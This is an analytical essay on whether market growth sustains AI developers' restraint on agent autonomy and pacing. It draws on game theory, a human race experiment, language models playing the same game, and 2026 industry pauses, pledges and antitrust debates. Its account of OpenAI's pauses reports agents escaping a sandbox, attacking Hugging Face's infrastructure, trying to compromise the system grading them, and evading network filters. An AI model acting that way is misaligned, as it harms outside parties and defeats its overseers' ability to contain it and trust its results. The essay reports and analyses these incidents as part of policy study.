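The market for agents has both kinds of growth, and revenue figures don't show how much comes from each. A company that buys more agents next year because its staff have learned to work with them adds to outside growth, while one that waits until agents can finish a job unattended adds to growth only after developers have dropped their limits. Limits on autonomy probably slow growth less than pacing does, because a developer can keep improving its models while a person still approves payments. Better models might even make those approvals less of a nuisance, since there would be fewer mistakes to correct.

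The theory therefore supports restraint most where customers are still learning to use agents that ask for approval, and least where future customers are waiting for agents that act without approval.

### Development that rivals can't see

Rivals can test a developer's products, but they can't watch its internal research. A developer could keep strict approval steps in the agents it sells while letting the same agents run its own experiments unattended. If this sped up its research, rivals would find out only when its next model came out.

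Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the firm deploys a capability, rivals can't see it and it produces no profit or risk. A firm that secretly races for L years while its rival paces builds a lead of L(1 − g). When the rival finds out, it races too but never closes the gap. From then on, the deviator earns exp(β(1 − g)L) times what it would have earned in an even race. N′ therefore stays above N permanently, and a longer lag increases the difference.

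The effect on pacing depends on the danger. When the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. When it is above the second, pacing can survive any lag, because each firm would pace even if its rival raced. In between, if the hazard always stays below the second cutoff, there is a longest lag at which pacing can hold. With a constant hazard above the safety threshold, a discount rate of 20 percent and the same α, β and g as in the three-region example, their formula gives:

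| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 5.2 percent | 0.6 years |
| 6 percent | 3.3 years |
| 7 percent | 10.2 years |

Most of these lags are long because profits in the example respond slowly to capabilities. Doubling every rate, including the hazards, halves the lags. But even then, a small change in danger greatly changes how soon firms need to learn of each other's progress. Firms near the lower cutoff need to know within months, while firms near the upper one could wait for years. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so early disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

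Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal research could shorten the lag. For agents, evaluators would have to report both how capable a developer's models are and how much autonomy it allows them in its own laboratory.

Better information can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. If delays are long, both may race until disaster, because news of a stop would arrive too late for the other firm to follow. If delays are short, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has.

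The outcome also depends on trust when each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Slightly faster detection can then make things worse, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Only much faster detection restores that equilibrium.

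Developers can put approval steps back, so their choice is less drastic than that of a firm that can never restart. A developer that restores its limits first loses sales while it waits for others to follow, but it can drop them again if nobody does. Detection therefore probably helps developers restrain agents more reliably than it helps the firms in *Racing to Ruin* show restraint. The exception would be a developer that has reorganized its research around unattended agents and can't easily go back.

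### People in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when a small lead can decide the outcome. The experimenters recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 completed the experiment. Every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

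The game lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100, worth £2. Tied players shared the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each expect to earn 59. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect about 61 in the 10 percent treatment, 27 in the 60 percent and 7 in the 90 percent. Mutual restraint was therefore more profitable in the two riskier treatments, the equivalent of C above N. But a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. Even in the 90 percent treatment, that choice would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. The rival could recover only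 by choosing Unsafe too.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent treatment and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent treatments. The experimenters had predicted a difference between those two but found none. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. In a regression without interaction effects, the odds were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. This resembles the punishment in the repeated game, although participants here seem to have been trying more to keep up with the rival than to deter it.

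The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and no longer so when the experimenters left out each participant's first move. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed. In the simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experimenters also looked for the effect only after their main predictions had failed.

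If the effect is real, growth could fail to protect restraint even when it raises future profits, because a developer that is losing ground may respond to its rival's lead rather than to the size of the market. The incentive constraint can account for this, since a developer that expects to lose its share has less to forfeit. But the participants may simply have disliked being behind.

Participants in this game made their own decisions in about 20 minutes, for a few pounds. A company's decisions pass through managers, lawyers and investors, and it can observe a market for months before it changes a limit. A setback in the game hit only the player who won or tied, so the experiment is better evidence about lasting leads than about shared danger. It also did not vary demand, so it does not test the effect of growth.

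### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. They compared seven models, with 60 sequences of play from each, against the human results. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe at very different rates:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
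| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| Humans | 56 percent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's previous move was a poor predictor of its choices. That move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose predictors ranked in the same order as people's.

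The effect of falling behind was inconsistent. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. The reversal may come from the scoring, since a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. Position made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe.

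The description of the executive mattered far more. For the models that Pham and colleagues tested with the full range of descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the game only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. In another test, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with arbitrary letters changed how models played, and they also failed the comprehension check for that version.

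These results are very weak evidence about how AI developers will behave. They would matter more if a developer let a language model decide when its agents need approval. The developer's instructions to that model could then affect the limits on the agents more than the risk of an accident or a rival's lead does.

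## What developers did in 2026 while demand rose

Leading developers made several public decisions about restraint in 2026, while their sales multiplied. Almost all of these concerned pacing or how they used their own models in the laboratory, rather than how much a customer's agent may do without approval.

### A weaker promise and two pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the repeated game, a firm holds back as long as its rivals do. Anthropic's new condition depends instead on how capable its rivals' models are, so the pledge would not bind Anthropic if a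 rival had an equally capable model, even if that rival was holding back.

OpenAI's pauses followed failures to control its own agents. In July, about 1,200 agents it was testing on hacking problems escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board.

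OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and stopped work on its next model, Astra. The training pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in August. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, according to AFP.

A longer pause followed that month. OpenAI said it was pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network filters and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The pause was probably the strictest limit on agent autonomy that any large developer announced in 2026,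 because a model without tools can't act as an agent. But it applied inside OpenAI, not to the agents that customers were using.

A company whose agents have just attacked another company has reasons to stop that don't depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI also accepted some cost. It had already said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

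### Pledges in September

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed that each leading company give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

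Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said in response that OpenAI would follow. Nothing suggests that either company would withdraw its pledge if the other broke its own.

The evaluators could in principle report whether a company had paused. According to ABC News, the plan gives them offices, badges and company laptops. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in with less access than promised, partly to protect the laboratories' intellectual property.

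On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These rivals made the commitments together, but a company that broke them would risk only damage to its reputation and the other companies' response.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests why developers might match each other's safety practices without any threat. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a developer that dropped its limits would lose recruits, and perhaps customers, to rivals that kept theirs, which would lower D and make restraint easier to sustain. Thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects some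 candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

### Six weeks, and a ceiling on superintelligence

Amodei published that second essay on November 30. Anthropic had gone public on the Nasdaq eleven days earlier and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

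Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and will move more than 100 others.

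After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. For now, he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

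It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay could halve its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates from a model of AI progress that the postponement sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of very rapid progress, Lifland expects a longer delay, of about two weeks, to the full automation of AI research.

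If Lifland is right, the postponement does little for safety and reduces Anthropic's lead by less than Amodei implies, so it is weaker evidence that the company will sacrifice profit to hold back.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a pause that was a cover for racing ahead.

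OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far the capabilities of AI systems may exceed those of people. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

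This is the closest any of these companies came to asking for conditional restraint. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* summarizes OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that slows down on its own can't tell whether the others are doing the same.

OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, would only partly solve this problem. It describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Diario TI also cites criticism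 that OpenAI has not said who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a laboratory that broke them. Even an accurate measure of capability would not show how much freedom a developer gives its agents.

| Step in 2026 | Did it depend on rivals? | Duration | Cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new pause policy, February | Yes, on its lead over them | Open-ended | None, since it loosened a promise | The published policy |
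| OpenAI's first training pause, summer | No | Two weeks | A short delay to training | The incident, which the evaluator METR investigated, more than the pause |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | No | Uncertain (one commenter guesses six weeks) | Lost ground to rivals, by OpenAI's account | Little |
| Access for evaluators, September | OpenAI followed Anthropic | Open-ended | Some risk to trade secrets | As much as the evaluators may see and report |
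| White House accord, September | The companies signed together | Open-ended | The cost of controls and audits | The results of audits, if published |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | No | At least six weeks | Part of a lead of a few months at most | Little without inside access |
| OpenAI's limits on capability, November | Yes, it wants all leading developers to adopt them | Only a proposal | None so far | Perplexity figures that outsiders can't reproduce |

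### Customers' agents

None of the voluntary steps that Mynavi News lists for Anthropic changes when a customer's agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's limits concern how capable a model may be, so they wouldn't change this either. According to OpenAI's announcement, the public version of Astra refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. This restricts what customers can ask for, but it doesn't change how far an agent may go before a person approves the next step.

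Claude Code's users were giving it more autonomy at the start of the year, but they were choosing among settings Anthropic already offered. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that Anthropic loosened a limit.

Developers can change approval settings in ordinary software updates, and nobody appears to keep a dated record of such changes across companies. This gap is serious because a developer could delay its next model while letting its current agents do more.

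A delay in pretraining might even encourage a developer to run more unattended agents, because it frees computing power, at least for a while. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and it may be using its chips for other research. But it would be a mistake to count slower development as evidence of restraint on autonomy, because it could make that restraint harder.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

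Developers could remove much of their uncertainty about each other by signing an agreement to slow down, but this might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

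Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If restricting output were the agreement's only purpose, it would be illegal per se, and a safety justification would be unlikely to change that. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each chose its own timetable.

An agreement on approval steps for agents would raise similar questions. An analysis published by Mondaq treats agreements on deployment conditions and technical standards as legally riskier than sharing technical information about threats. By that reasoning, rivals would take a legal risk if they privately promised each other not to sell agents that pay without asking. An open standard such as the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* is probably easier to defend, because any developer can adopt it and it could enlarge the market.

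The law allows each company to decide on its own to hold back, so the tacit cooperation in the repeated game is still possible. But fear of a lawsuit discourages companies from talking to each other, which would help them settle on the same rule, such as a common spending cap.

Even public statements may carry some legal risk. In September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the executives' replies to Amodei on September 12 and a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally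 slow" development and asked for government support for a global slowdown.

The case depends on whether the public replies amounted to an agreement, because the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. As of November 8, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the lawsuit only as a new one challenging alleged coordination.

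Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. AI companies went further and asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

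Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the division, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

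The Justice Department is reportedly considering new antitrust guidance, which could be modeled on a 2014 statement it issued with the Federal Trade Commission that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. Such guidance could let developers tell each other how their agents had failed, but according to Mondaq, it probably would not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so it might not protect companies from lawsuits by customers. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

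### The moat

Ferguson's remark reflects a common suspicion that leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. UA.News reports that critics gained another argument in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress.

The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually shape regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument about AI is public and most of the public is wary of the industry. Diario TI adds that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, not to smaller ones. President Trump made almost the opposite complaint from Ferguson's, asking why executives would want regulation that he thought could bankrupt them.

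Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on who has to follow it. A leader that delays its own model gives competitors time to catch up, so Anthropic's six-week delay would do little to protect its position. A law that forced newcomers to pay for audits and evaluators once they neared the frontier could protect incumbents well, even if it also made AI safer. The same applies to limits on agents. A developer that chooses on its own to require approval for payments makes it easier for others to win its customers, but it would gain from a rule that every newcomer had to follow and only large companies could easily afford.

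### What would count as a test

Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory predicts restraint during rapid growth, but the events of 2026 are weak evidence for it. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February and delayed pretraining in November. Its sales were growing quickly at both times, and faster in the first half of the year, so growth alone can't explain why it moved in opposite directions.

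Rotemberg and Saloner's theory is no more useful for explaining these decisions. Anthropic was selling far more in November than in February, but in their model the level of demand matters only relative to expected future demand, and outsiders don't know what the company expected when it made each decision.

The sell-off in AI shares in early November counts slightly against the growth theory. Investors had lowered their valuation of the industry's future profits, which under the theory should have weakened restraint, yet Anthropic announced its delay less than four weeks later. However, Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the sell-off, and its own shares sold well.

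The evidence of danger changed more clearly between February and November. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and Amodei cited that attack as one of his main reasons for wanting to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's theory of pacing, a greater risk of disaster can make restraint worthwhile even if expected demand stays the same. Most of the steps were also unilateral, so there is little sign that fear of rivals' retaliation sustained them.

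A real test would compare limits on agents with both sales and forecasts. If several developers loosened their approval rules in a quarter when sales jumped far above the level they expected to last, that would support Rotemberg and Saloner. Loosening the rules after cutting their forecasts, while current sales held up, would support Haltiwanger and Harrington. Better models would complicate either result, because developers also have good reason to drop approval steps when their agents make fewer mistakes. The clearest cases would be changes in the rules for a model already on sale, with no incident or new safeguard to explain them.

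Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, so outsiders will be able to compare its sales with analysts' forecasts. They would also need to know the date of every change in approval rules and how long rivals took to respond. Suppose one developer let its agents pay without asking, and the others kept their confirmation screens for years while losing customers to it. The threat of retaliation could not have sustained the limit in that case, and neither theory would explain why the others kept it.
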